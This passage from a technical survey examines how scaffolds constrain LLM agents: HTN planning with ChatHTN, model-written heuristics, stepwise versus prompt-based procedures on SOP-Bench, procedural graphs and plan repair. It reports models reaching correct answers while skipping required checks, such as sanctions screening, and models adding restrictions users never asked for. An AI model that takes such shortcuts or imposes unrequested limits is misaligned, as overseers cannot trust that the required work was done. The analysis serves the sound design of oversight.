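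However, the argument concerns a simulated world and makes three assumptions about it:

- **The action descriptions are correct.** If the description of flying doesn't mention fuel, the planner can return a plan in which the plane has none.
- **The stated effects are what the user wants.** If the effect of a delivery is only that the package is at its destination, a plan that delivers it a month late is acceptable.
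- **The planner knows the full state.** If its records put a truck in the wrong place, a plan that uses the truck can be correct in simulation and impossible in reality. The same is true if someone moves the truck before the plan begins.

The guarantee also applies only to the moment each task ends. Suppose the list is "clean the kitchen, then move the muddy boots through it". The plan achieves both tasks in order, but the kitchen may be dirty at the end. If the kitchen has to stay clean, the author must add another check after the boots task.

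A plan that is sound in this sense can also depart from the library's methods. The methods might require an inspection before every flight, but ChatGPT's steps could leave it out and still get the package to the second airport. This can happen even if the library has a method for the flight, because ChatHTN also queries ChatGPT when its methods apply but don't lead to a complete plan. To make the inspection compulsory, the library's author would have to put it in the flying action's precondition or the task's effects.

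### Why the planner can still miss a plan

A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. ChatHTN is sound but not complete. When its methods fail on a task, it queries ChatGPT for one sequence of actions. If the sequence is wrong, the planner doesn't request another at that point, even though a correct one may exist.

The planner also inherits a problem from SHOP, which can follow one method forever even when another would have worked. Steps from ChatGPT caused infinite loops too, so Muñoz-Avila and colleagues made the program record each combination of state and task and abandon any combination that recurs. As described, this could rule out valid plans. If a job requires a truck to drive the same circuit twice, the truck may begin the second circuit in the same state as the first, and the planner would then reject the second circuit as a loop.

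### ChatHTN's tests

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN on package delivery, household cleaning, and search and rescue with a drone. They used one problem for each, chosen so that it involved every compound task. They then removed methods from the library, either one at a time or all the methods for one task. ChatGPT gives different answers to the same prompt, so they allowed up to five attempts in each test. The results for package delivery show how much the number of attempts varied:

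| Methods removed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1, without ChatGPT |
| All for truck transport | 2 |
| All for plane transport | 1 |
| All for the delivery as a whole | 4 |
| One of the two for the delivery as a whole | 5 |

ChatHTN eventually found a plan in every test with missing methods. It succeeded on the first attempt in all the household tests, and also in the search-and-rescue tests except when the top-level task had no methods, which took two attempts. Delivery was probably the hardest because ChatGPT had to write the entire journey as single actions, at least nine in the example above, instead of filling one gap. Its answer can contain only primitive tasks, so it couldn't reuse the library's methods for trucks and planes.

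Some removals made no difference. For example, a method that covers only the case where the package has already arrived isn't needed if the package hasn't arrived yet.

Each domain also had an unsolvable version of the problem, made by removing a necessary condition. ChatHTN returned no plan for any of these versions, although it called ChatGPT three or four times on each and received a sequence of actions every time. These tests illustrate the soundness argument but add little support to it, because the argument doesn't depend on test results.

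The tests provide less evidence about how useful ChatHTN would be in practice, because one problem per domain and no more than five attempts are too few for a reliable success rate. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues also describe a test with every method removed, but their results table has no row for it.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, from 2024, and current models presumably need fewer attempts. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best models had caught up with leading planners. The researchers still checked every plan with VAL, a plan validator, and discarded those that failed, because a model can't guarantee that its plans are valid.

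### Letting a model guide the search

In ChatHTN, the model's answer becomes part of the plan, so the planner has to test it. A model can also help without writing any part of the plan, as when Meneguzzi and colleagues had language models write heuristics. The planner uses the heuristics' estimates of the remaining work to decide which partial plan to work on next.

For each domain, the researchers gave the model the formal description, the smallest and largest problems, and an example heuristic from another domain. They prompted it to identify the main bottleneck and work out minimum costs for the remaining tasks. The model then wrote a Python class with one part that runs before the search and another that scores each partial plan from its current state and remaining tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 20 candidates for each domain, and other models wrote between 4 and 40. The researchers tried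 each candidate on the domain's smallest problem and discarded those that crashed or took more than 60 seconds.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic for moving crates that counts work a standard heuristic can miss. If other crates are stacked where a crate has to go, the model's heuristic adds four actions for each of them: lift, load, unload and drop. TDG, one of the standard heuristics, estimates each task using whichever method gives the lowest estimate, regardless of the state. For crates, that is the method for a crate that is already in place, so TDG can greatly underestimate the remaining work.

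With the model and search algorithm chosen in advance for each domain, the planner solved 143 of the 180 problems, compared with 132 for TDG and 130 for the other standard heuristic. The 143 includes every problem solved by any of the chosen model's candidate heuristics, so matching it would require running several heuristics. Choosing the best model for each problem after seeing the results raised the total to 155. PANDA, a stronger planner, solved 153 with its best heuristic.

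Only 563 of the 928 candidate heuristics loaded in the planner, and only 482 solved at least one problem. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 produced usable code in only one of the six domains Meneguzzi and colleagues tested.

These failures can't make a returned plan wrong. The planner still determines which methods apply and which actions are possible, and the heuristic only changes the order in which the planner tries them. In the earlier trip example, a bad heuristic might rank the nonstop flight first, but the planner would only take longer to reach the connecting flight.

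The planner in these experiments also never discards a partial plan because of its score, even if the score is infinite. A bad heuristic therefore can't rule out the only solution, though it can delay the search past the 30-minute limit for each problem. It can also lead the planner to a valid plan that is longer than necessary.

This assumes that the heuristic only returns a number. Because it is model-written code that runs inside the planner, it needs a sandbox, just as ProcLLM's scripts do.

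### Office, web and coding tasks

Part of the soundness argument applies to any scaffold. If a scaffold marks a task as finished only after its check passes, every check has passed by the time it reports the job complete. In ChatHTN, this means the plan achieves its tasks, because the checks are exact and the simulated world contains nothing beyond its description. Both conditions usually fail in office, web and coding tasks.

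Some intended effects are easy to state formally. A program can check that a booking exists, that its dates match the request and that the total is within budget. It can't check as easily that a hotel is "suitable" or that a report is clear. In coding, a program can confirm that all the tests pass, but passing them guarantees correct behaviour only in the cases they cover.

Another difficulty is detecting unwanted changes. ChatHTN's action descriptions list everything each action changes, so the planner can assume that everything else stays the same. Nobody has such a list for a shopping website. An agent might buy the right product but also add a warranty, which a check for the product wouldn't detect. Rosset and colleagues' verifier reviews the whole run again for unrequested changes, because no list of criteria can anticipate them all, but this review is also a model's judgement and can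 be wrong.

The timing of the check also matters. ChatHTN rejects a bad sequence during simulation, whereas a scaffold may check a flight only after paying for it. Formal checks should therefore come before actions that are hard to undo. For example, the scaffold could compare the dates and price at checkout with the request before the agent pays.

Checks by someone other than the agent may also help. In Advani's data, false successes made up only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so other differences between domains could explain the low figure.

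A guarantee is therefore realistic for the parts of a job that a program can compare with reliable records, such as dates, sums and permissions. For the rest, a developer can only measure how often the checks are wrong. In the trip example, if the booking system's records are correct, a scaffold could guarantee that the hotel is booked for the right nights and within budget, but not that the traveller will like it.

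## Advising the model or fixing the order of its steps

An agent can give the right answer without doing the work that was supposed to produce it. This may not matter to someone using an agent to plan a trip, but a bank that screens its business customers has to show that it carried out every check. The scaffold's designer therefore has to decide how far to control the agent's steps as well as their results.

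*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) distinguishes advisory from enforced decomposition. In advisory decomposition, the scaffold shows the model how the task breaks down but lets it depart from that breakdown, while in enforced decomposition the scaffold controls the order and gives the model one step at a time.

### Four levels of control

In practice there are degrees between the two. The table shows four common designs, from the loosest to the strictest.

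| Design | What the program does | Can the model skip steps? | Can it reorder or add steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt | Shows the whole procedure at the start | Yes | Yes |
| Guidance refreshed at each step | Works out where the model has got to and shows advice for that point | Yes | Yes |
| Steps released one at a time | Shows the current step, and the next one only when the model reports that it has finished | Only by reporting work it hasn't done | Only within a step |
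| Procedure compiled into code | Runs the steps itself and calls the model for particular jobs, such as writing a summary | No | No |

ProcLLM releases tasks one at a time and checks each result, so it is less likely to accept a false report. But the model can still act ahead of the current step if every tool is available from the start, as in ProcLLM.

The systems in this section use sequences, graphs or ordinary programs rather than full HTNs. None of them searches among methods or backtracks from dead ends. The evidence about sequences still applies to a totally ordered network with one method per task, because a program expands such a network into a sequence. It applies less well to procedures that branch, because a fixed list of steps has no preconditions and has to describe both branches in words and let the model choose.

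### A hierarchy in the prompt alone

A hierarchy can help a model even if no program enforces it. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* tests prompts based on Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK), a framework previously used in education. Like an HTN, a TMK model breaks tasks down and describes how to carry them out, but it also records why each action is necessary.

The tests use blocks-world problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark. In one version, random strings replace familiar words such as "stack", so the model can't rely on what it has read about blocks. A reasoning model solved 31.5% of these problems without a TMK prompt and up to 97.3% with one.

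That is a larger gain than most scaffolds achieve, and it came from the prompt alone. This is another reason to give the unaided agent the same advice when testing a scaffold. However, these problems are short and self-contained. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent can keep following the procedure as search results and error messages pile up in its context, as an agent booking a trip must.

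### Testing the same procedure both ways

Schabert and Peters compared the loosest design in the table with stepwise release on *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has more than 2,000 tasks based on standard operating procedures (SOPs), an organisation's written instructions for recurring jobs. Industry experts wrote the procedures for jobs such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and detecting referral fraud. Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped refine the text and generated the tools and test data, which the experts then checked. The tools are mock-ups that return stored answers, so they never time out or change their format as real ones might.

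The procedures include problems found in real ones, such as ambiguous instructions and unnecessary tools. When Nandi and colleagues removed 20 irrelevant tools from a video-annotation task and left the 6 relevant ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 20.8% to 37%. The best score on each procedure, across all the models and agents they tried, ranged from 100% for patient registration to below 60% for business verification.

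Schabert and Peters first rewrote the procedures in more precise language. In one condition, the model received the whole rewritten procedure in its prompt. In the other, it called a tool named `run_sop`, which returned the same procedure one step at a time. The model carried out each step, reported what it had done and only then received the next one.

They tested four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. Each model attempted each task once under each condition, for a total of 15,475 trials across 13 SOP-Bench domains with one procedure each. The main results exclude the video annotation domain because its procedure branches too widely for their measure of whether a model followed it.

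That measure is process adherence, the share of trials in which the model called at least half of the tools expected for the task. If *N* is the set of expected tools and *C* is the set of tools the model called, a trial counts as adherent when

|*C* ∩ *N*| / |*N*| ≥ 0.5

If a task calls for six tools, a run counts as adherent when the agent uses three of them, even if it calls them in the wrong order, gives them the wrong inputs or ignores their outputs. Extra tools don't count against the run.

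Grounded success is the share of all trials that are both adherent and correct. Ungrounded success is the share that are correct but not adherent. Raw accuracy, which most benchmarks report, is the sum of the two.

### What stepwise release changed

| Model | Adherence, whole procedure in prompt | Adherence, one step at a time | Grounded success, whole procedure in prompt | Grounded success, one step at a time | Change in raw accuracy (points) |
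|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | 61.0% | 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 |

Adherence rose for every model. Ungrounded successes fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials, depending on the model, to 0.2–0.3%.

Ministral, the small model, gained 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.6) in grounded success, which counts only correct answers from trials in which it used the tools. Its raw accuracy rose by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. The other 4.2 points match the fall in correct answers it gave without using the tools.

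The larger models all lost raw accuracy, but for different reasons. DeepSeek's grounded success barely changed, so its loss came from giving up shortcuts that had produced correct answers. GLM 5 gave up shortcuts too, but more than half of its loss came from lower grounded success. That drop is less certain, because GLM 5's grounded success rises by 0.8 points when domains rather than trials are weighted equally.

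Stepwise release also made the larger models more predictable. GLM 5 used six different sequences of tool calls to classify dangerous goods when the procedure was in the prompt, but only one with stepwise release. Across all domains, the share of adherent trials that followed the most common sequence rose from 65% to 78% for DeepSeek and from 70% to 77% for GLM 5. The smaller increases for Kimi and Ministral could be due to chance. Ministral followed the procedure more often with stepwise release, but it also used more distinct sequences.

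All this cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much per trial because the agent made more model calls and each call included the whole conversation so far. Stepwise release shortened the instructions but not the conversation history, so it didn't test the narrower context discussed earlier. Schabert and Peters didn't use prompt caching, which would have reduced the difference by letting the provider charge less for text it had already processed.

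### Where fixing the order did harm

The effect of stepwise release varied widely between procedures. Averaged over the four models, it raised grounded success by 39.8 points in detecting traffic spoofing and by 13.3 points in registering patients, but lowered it by 21.6 points in classifying videos and by 14.0 points in the harder of two referral-fraud procedures. The gains came mostly where models had often failed to follow the procedure in the prompt, and the large losses came in procedures with decision trees.

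Nandi and colleagues wrote an easy and a hard version of the referral-fraud procedure. The easy version has three tools and three possible outcomes. The hard one has six tools and seven possible enforcement actions, which depend on past violations and the severity of the risk. Stepwise release lowered the score by 6.4 points on the easy version, less than half the drop on the hard one.

Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead. In a customer-service procedure from their pilot runs, for example, two steps contained a decision tree for closing or escalating a case. The conditions for escalation came first, so the model matched one and escalated before it reached the conditions for closing. With the whole procedure in its prompt, a model could compare both sets of conditions before deciding.

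Enforcing an order also enforces the author's mistakes, but the step-by-step record makes them easier to find. An AI agent given the records of the failed steps fixed this mistake in less than a minute by putting the conditions for closing the case first. The change reduced the penalty for stepwise release in that domain from 14 points to 4.

Part of the largest loss may come from how Schabert and Peters measured adherence. The video-classification procedure didn't specify which tools each case required, so their standard was the set of tools that most correct runs had used when the procedure was in the prompt. A model that reached the right answer by another route under stepwise release could be counted as not following the procedure. They used the same approach for customer service. Without these two domains, the gain in grounded success was 8.8 points for Ministral and 5.0 for DeepSeek,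 and the changes for GLM 5 and Kimi were close to zero. But this way of choosing the expected tools can't explain the losses on referral fraud, where they came from the procedure itself.

A program could check an HTN's preconditions and give the model only the steps for the matching branch, so the model wouldn't have to look ahead to choose a branch. Schabert and Peters suggest something similar for future work.

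### How much of the effect comes from the order

In a separate study with DeepSeek V3.2, Schabert and Peters compared the original procedures with their rewritten versions:

| What the model received | Raw accuracy | Grounded success |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure in the prompt | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Original procedure plus a description of the tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Rewritten procedure in the prompt | 82.6% | 78.4% |
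| Rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

Rewriting the instructions raised raw accuracy by 21.8 points, far more than releasing the steps one at a time raised any model's average. It helped to name the tool and its inputs for each step, give exact thresholds and cover unusual cases. For example, an instruction to calculate a safety score became a requirement to call a particular tool. Adding words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" made almost no difference by itself.

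The clearer text also made it easier to guess answers. The share of correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1%, and releasing the steps one at a time lowered it to 0.2%. For DeepSeek, then, the rewrite produced most of the accuracy, and stepwise release mainly stopped the shortcuts. Schabert and Peters didn't test stepwise release with the original text, so it is unclear whether it would have helped more with vague instructions.

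They also corrected several procedures after studying the step-by-step records, using some tasks that later appeared in the evaluation. They made no similar corrections based on conversations from the prompt condition, and this difference may have favoured stepwise release.

The adherence results depend on the threshold too. If a trial has to include every expected tool, stepwise release lowers adherence from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi. It isn't clear which threshold is fairer, because the benchmark doesn't list the tools each task strictly requires. A list based on successful runs with either the prompt or stepwise release makes the other method look worse. Ministral gave fewer ungrounded answers with stepwise release under every definition Schabert and Peters tried, but the result for the larger models depends on the definition.

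Some of the improvement in adherence also follows directly from the design, because a model that must report on each step before it receives the next will usually call more of the expected tools than a model that can answer at once. The results do show that the models generally carried out the steps instead of making up reports, which the design did not guarantee.

Finally, stepwise release combined three changes, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The model saw shorter instructions, couldn't see later steps, and received extra advice with each step, such as to treat an empty tool result as a success. A developer would want to know whether showing the model the current step helps by itself, or only when the later steps are also hidden.

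### Highlighting the current step without hiding the rest

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, tested this more directly on SOPBench, a different benchmark with a very similar name. A program translated each procedure into pseudo-code, informal text resembling a computer program, without using a language model. For example, the function for a credit-card application calls a smaller function that checks whether the customer's username exists. The smaller function contains the rule, how to verify it, and an instruction for the model to return a verdict with evidence.

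The structure resembles an HTN with one method per task, and the scaffold keeps the unfinished functions on a stack. It shows the model only the top function, which is about 570 characters long in the banking tasks, compared with about 10,000 for the official text. The model can still skip a check or act early, because the scaffold records these deviations but doesn't block them. This puts it at the second level of control, even though it shows the model as little of the procedure as stepwise release does.

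The table gives the share of 125 banking tasks that four of the six models completed correctly.

| Model | Official text in prompt | Pseudo-code in prompt | Pseudo-code, current function only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Again, rewriting the procedure made a large difference for some models. DeepSeek gained 16 points from the pseudo-code alone, and another 6.4 when the scaffold showed one function at a time. Qwen3.7-Plus gained only 3.2 points from the scaffold, which could be due to chance. But when Yu and colleagues combined the results from seven domains, they found that the scaffold improved both strong models. One solved 58 tasks only with the scaffold and 19 only without it, and the other solved 75 only with it and 31 only without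 it.

The two weakest models scored 14 and 26 points lower with the scaffold. Schabert and Peters found almost the opposite, with the small model gaining the most. The results probably differ because of how much the model has to do to keep track of its position in the procedure. The server that Schabert and Peters used does nearly all of this, and the model only has to report that it has finished a step. In Yu and colleagues' scaffold, the model has to use a special tool to enter each function, return from it and choose branches. Yu and colleagues link the weak models' losses to doing this badly. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

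In another version, Yu and colleagues put the current function first and left the whole program below it. A strong model kept much of its gain in correctly refusing requests, and hiding the rest of the program added a smaller improvement. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the current function prominent, which can be done while still letting the model look ahead. If this is also true of procedures with decision trees, a scaffold that shows the whole procedure and marks the current step could avoid some of the losses that Schabert and Peters found.

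### Advice from a procedural graph

*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that gives the model new advice before every action. It stores its knowledge in a graph whose nodes are mostly tools and reasoning steps. An arrow from one node to another means the second may follow the first. Each arrow can carry notes on when to take it, how to proceed and what to avoid.

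In one of their examples, from a simulated lending company, an arrow leads from forecasting cash flow to requesting funds. It applies when the company's money will run out sooner than its safety margin allows. The arrow comes with guidance to ask early, because funding takes time to arrive, and a warning not to make a second request while one is pending.

Before each action, the scaffold does the following:

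1. It looks for a node whose name exactly matches the agent's last action. At the start of the job, it uses a special start node.
2. It collects the arrows that lead out from that node, and those that lead on from the next nodes. If no node matches, it takes the whole graph.
3. It gives this part of the graph to a guidance model, along with the current request or observation and the last three steps of the run.
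4. The guidance model writes advice for the present situation, and the scaffold adds it to the agent's prompt.
5. The agent chooses its next action, and may ignore the advice.

The connected steps matter because they can include prerequisites. If the scaffold retrieved only the note most similar to "submit the answer", it might leave out the instruction to check the answer first.

The scaffold finds the agent's position from its last action alone, whereas ProcLLM keeps a stack of unfinished tasks. In the trip example, a flight search would lead to the same node for the outbound and return flights. The guidance model might distinguish them from the last three steps, but the graph doesn't record which flight is already settled.

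Lu and colleagues compared the graph with a plain agent and six other ways of giving an agent procedural advice or past experience. They used four models and six benchmarks, which covered factual questions, long conversations, professional work, household tasks, customer service and tool calls. Across the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the graph beat the best alternative in 19, tied with it in 2 and lost to it in 3.

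Most of the individual wins are uncertain. On the tool-calling benchmark, for example, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 67% of 100 tasks with the graph and 58% with the best alternatives, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (about 58–76% and 48–68%). The overall pattern is stronger evidence than any single result. Lu and colleagues report a probability of less than 0.001 that the pattern would arise by chance, but this treats the 24 comparisons as independent even though the four models faced the same test tasks.

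The gains also came with extra model calls, because the guidance model runs before every action. On subsets of three benchmarks, using Gemini 3.5 Flash, the graph increased token use by 33% for professional work, 55% for household tasks and 85% for conversations. The agent took fewer steps on the first two, but not enough to offset the tokens used for the advice.

More advice didn't always help. The plain agent completed 72.6% of the household tasks. It completed 81.5% with advice based on the nearby part of the graph, but 54.5% with advice based on the whole graph, when it also used more than five times as many tokens as the plain agent. Yu and colleagues' strong model performed well with a complete program in its context, but the scaffold had put the current part of the program first.

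Lu and colleagues tested only advisory alternatives, so their results suggest that a graph is a good way to give advice, but not that advice works better than enforcing an order.

### A graph that edits itself

A person can write the graph, or a model can build it from experience. In each round, the agent attempts a batch of training tasks with the current graph. The same model, in a second role called the refiner, compares the better runs with the worse ones and proposes nodes and arrows to add or delete. A program checks that the edited graph is well formed, for instance that every node leads to an end point. The agent then tries the new graph on separate validation tasks. If the agent scores at least as well as before, the scaffold keeps the changes. Otherwise, the scaffold returns to the old graph and shows the refiner the rejected edits in later rounds.

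A bad graph can hurt an agent's performance even when the agent is free to ignore it. On 56 test conversations that required a model to remember earlier instructions, the agent succeeded 87.5% of the time without a graph and 58.9% with one written by an expert. After the refiner revised the graph once, without the validation step, the success rate fell to 53.6%. With repeated revision and validation, it rose to 92.9%. The agent reached 91.1% with a graph built from scratch in the same way.

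The improvement over having no graph was three conversations out of 56, so it could easily be chance. The harm from the expert's graph was much larger, at 16 conversations. The results are stronger evidence for testing a procedure before giving it to an agent than for having a model write one.

The lending simulation gave a larger gain. It lasts up to 132 months and includes three financial crises. Over ten rounds, the refiner first added steps to check the company's cash and forecast when it would run out, and then a step to read notes from earlier months. In 20 test runs, the company survived to the end 85% of the time with the final graph and never without one. Advice about timing is particularly valuable here because new funding takes one to six months to arrive, and a company that waits until it is short of cash may run out before the funding arrives.

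In a separate comparison with other graphs and four models, the effect on survival was smaller. Survival rose from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Gemini 3.5 Flash failed every time with or without the graph. So the 85% result shows what the method can achieve in one setting, but doesn't predict the gain for other models.

### Compiling the procedure into code

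*Universal Deep Research* (Belcak and Molchanov, 2025) takes the most control away from the model. The system writes research reports. The user describes a research strategy in plain English, and a language model turns it into a Python function. The function then runs, calling a model only where the strategy requires one, for example to suggest search phrases or summarise results. Its variables hold everything found so far, so no single model call has to contain the whole history. A context of 8,000 tokens was enough in their trials.

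The model can skip or reorder steps while writing the code, but not once the code is running. When Belcak and Molchanov let the model write the code however it chose, it often left out steps and added restrictions that the user hadn't asked for. So they had it write the code step by step, with a comment before each part naming the step of the strategy it carries out. They report that this nearly eliminated the problem. A user can also read the code before running it.

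They had earlier tried putting the strategy in a reasoning model's prompt and found that approach fragile. They give no success rates for either approach, so this is a report of experience with models from 2025 or earlier rather than a measured comparison.

The drawback is that the user has to make every decision about the order in advance. The code can contain loops and conditions, but the user can't redirect it while it runs, only stop it. Belcak and Molchanov also found that writing a strategy good enough for many kinds of question was tedious, even for people who liked having the control. They recommend giving users a library of strategies to adapt.

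### A regulated identity check

One SOP-Bench procedure, Know Your Business, covers the checks a company makes before it deals with another business. The agent has to verify the business's registration, licences, tax details and owners, and look for people under sanctions. It then approves the business or escalates the case to a person.

This is where models took the most shortcuts. With the procedure in the prompt, 31–49% of each model's correct answers came from trials that didn't follow it. With stepwise release, the share was 8% for Ministral and zero for the other three models. But total accuracy also fell:

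| Model | Correct answers on 90 tasks, whole procedure in prompt | Of these, ungrounded | Correct answers on 90 tasks, one step at a time | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 | 39 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 | 54 | 0 |

An agent that approves a business without checking for sanctions hasn't done the job, even if the business turns out to have none. The enforced version is therefore easier to defend to a regulator, although putting the procedure in the prompt is the better choice on accuracy alone. Still, an agent that gets 36 of 90 cases wrong, as Kimi did, is not ready to approve businesses by itself.

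Stepwise release isn't strict enough here, because a trial counted as adherent if the agent used half the expected tools. A safer design would have a program run the compulsory searches and block approval until the log contains a result for each. In HTN terms, those results would be preconditions of the approval action. If a search failed or returned a possible match, the only applicable method would be to escalate the case. The model could still do the parts that need judgement, such as deciding whether two differently spelled names belong to the same person.

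Softer control can also produce good results with a strong model. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused all 86 requests that broke a rule, although the scaffold never blocked an action. But with only 86 cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%. A program that blocks the action doesn't depend on the model following the rule, provided someone has written the rule correctly.

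### An open-ended research job

Suppose someone wants a report on why a city's bus use has fallen. The agent may begin with fares and then discover that the transport authority changed how it counts passengers, which might explain most of the apparent decline. A good researcher would drop the original plan and investigate the counting method, but the author of a fixed procedure could hardly have known to include that step.

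Code can allow some discovery. In Belcak and Molchanov's "intensive" strategy, a model reads the results of the first searches and suggests two new phrases for the next round, so it could search for the change in counting. But the strategy stops after two rounds, whether or not the agent has found the answer, because the user fixed that number at the start.

Following every step doesn't guarantee a sound report either. One of their sample reports, written by Llama 3.3 70B with the simplest strategy, covers the American stock market on 24 April 2025. It gives the closing value of the S&P 500 index as 5,375.86, then describes the index as rising above 5,481.05 in the same rally. The strategy has steps for searching and writing but none for checking the finished report, so nothing in the code would have caught the contradiction.

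Advice suits this kind of work better, since the agent can ignore it when the evidence supports a different step. The closest test is GDPval, the benchmark of open-ended professional tasks that Lu and colleagues used. The procedural graph beat the best alternative by 1.4 to 7.4 points with all four models, but these margins are uncertain because there were only 44 test tasks.

Some parts of a research job still have a fixed order. The agent should search before it writes, and compare every figure in the draft with its source before it delivers the report. A scaffold could enforce just those two constraints and let the agent choose what to search for, how many rounds to run and when to change direction.

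## When a step fails or no method applies

A scaffold that controls the order of an agent's steps also has to decide what happens when the agent can't complete one. The right response depends on the cause. If a flight is full, the agent should try another, but if the library has no method that applies, it needs a new one.

### Four kinds of failure

The trip can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example | How a scaffold can detect it |
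|---|---|---|
| No method covers the task | The traveller needs a ferry, and the library covers only flights | The program finds no method for the task |
| A method's precondition doesn't hold | The only hotel method requires $180, and the traveller has $150 | The program tests the precondition against the current state |
| An action fails | The airline rejects the purchase because the flight is full | The tool returns an error or doesn't respond in time |
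| Every action succeeds but the result is wrong | The agent books the hotel for the wrong nights | A verifier compares the result with the request |

ProcLLM's program doesn't treat a missing method as a failure, though one should be easy to detect. If it finds no method for a task, it gives the task to the model as if it were primitive. The program also can't detect that a method is missing if the request never becomes a task of its own. Every request enters ProcLLM as "process user request", so a trip that needs a ferry would match the usual method, and only a check on the answer could reveal that it left out the ferry.

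Failures are harder to detect when the tool doesn't respond. If the agent sends a payment and the connection drops, the airline may or may not have issued the ticket. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that repeating the action blindly can create a duplicate. The agent can instead treat the outcome as unknown until it has checked with the service, for example by looking up the traveller's bookings before paying again.

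*Aegis* (2025), a study of agent failures, adapts HTNs to find the step that caused a wrong result. For the request "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option", the agent needs the user's profile to find the reservation, and needs both the reservation and the cheapest flight to make the change. The researchers match each tool call to one of these subtasks to see where the agent first departed from a correct solution. They also separate deciding whether the airline's rules allow a change from making the change, because mistakes in the two need different fixes.

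### Planning and acting

SHOP could backtrack and choose a cheaper flight because it had only simulated its earlier purchase. An agent that acts in the world can backtrack only if it can undo its actions.

Planning researchers call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. *POLAR* (2026) uses this definition in its work on preventing risky tool calls. An agent can reverse a free seat hold by releasing the seat, but it can't reverse the purchase of a nonrefundable ticket. Booking a hotel with a $20 cancellation fee is also irreversible, strictly speaking, because the agent can give up the room but can't recover all the money.

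Looking ahead takes time and requires a description of what each action does, so it isn't always worthwhile. De Silva (2017) says in *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* that it can be necessary when irreversible actions may lead to a dead end, when acting takes much longer than deliberating, or when actions use up important resources. For example, an agent can search for flights without much forethought, but buying a ticket spends money it may need later.

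### Choosing methods while acting

RAE, the engine that breaks tasks down as it acts, is short for Refinement Acting Engine. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso first described it in a 2016 textbook. In the version that *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* sets out, RAE keeps a stack of unfinished tasks. For each task, it records the method in use, the current step of that method, and the methods that have already failed. The procedure is:

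1. Observe the current state and choose a method that applies to the task and hasn't already failed.
2. Carry out the method's steps in order. If a step is itself a compound task, choose a method for it in the same way.
3. If an action fails, or a subtask has no untried method that applies, mark the current method as failed. Observe the state again and choose another.
4. If no other method applies, go up to the parent task and mark its method as failed too.
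5. If the top task runs out of methods, report failure.

If the airline rejects a purchase, RAE looks for another way to buy the outbound flight. If none works, it looks for another way to book the whole trip, such as by train.

RAE never returns to an earlier state, so this isn't backtracking. It chooses among the methods that apply now, which may differ from those that applied when the task began. Money already spent may rule out a method that would have worked an hour earlier, and a new discount may make another possible.

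By default, RAE doesn't repeat a method that has failed, even though it might work later. In a simulated warehouse, the researchers relaxed this rule and allowed up to two retries of a failed action, unless the cause was unlikely to go away, such as an unmet precondition. This would also suit an agent's tool calls. For example, the agent should retry a flight search that times out, but not a purchase that the airline rejects because the flight is full.

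RAE can also call a planner that simulates the available methods before it chooses one. Across five simulated robot domains, retries fell sharply with five simulations per choice, then more gradually as simulations increased to 250. The success rate generally improved more in domains with dead ends. In one of these, a robot could run out of power far from its charger, after which no choice of method would help.

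RAE's designers took inspiration from PRS, a control system for mobile robots, and RAE has much in common with belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent has beliefs about the world, goals to achieve (desires), and plans it has committed to (intentions). Its beliefs correspond to an HTN planner's state, its goals to compound tasks, and its plan rules to methods. Each rule has a context condition, which works like a method's precondition. If one rule fails, the agent tries another that applies.

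The main difference between HTN planners and BDI agents is that the planner finds a complete breakdown before anything happens, while the BDI agent acts as it goes. CANPlan, the agent language that de Silva builds on, allows both. A programmer can mark part of a program so that the agent starts it only after finding a complete breakdown that should succeed. For the trip, the programmer could mark the purchases but not the searches.

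### Repairing the rest of a plan

A planner that has already produced a complete plan can try to save most of it when something changes. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, studied several ways to do this. One of them, IPyHOPPER, works roughly as follows:

1. Keep the actions that the agent has already executed, and observe the current state.
2. Simulate the remaining actions from that state until one is impossible.
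3. Find the task whose method produced the impossible action, and break that task down again.
4. If no method works, do the same for its parent, and continue up the tree as far as necessary.
5. Simulate the rest of the plan. If another action fails, repair that one too. If even the top task has no workable breakdown, report that no repair exists.

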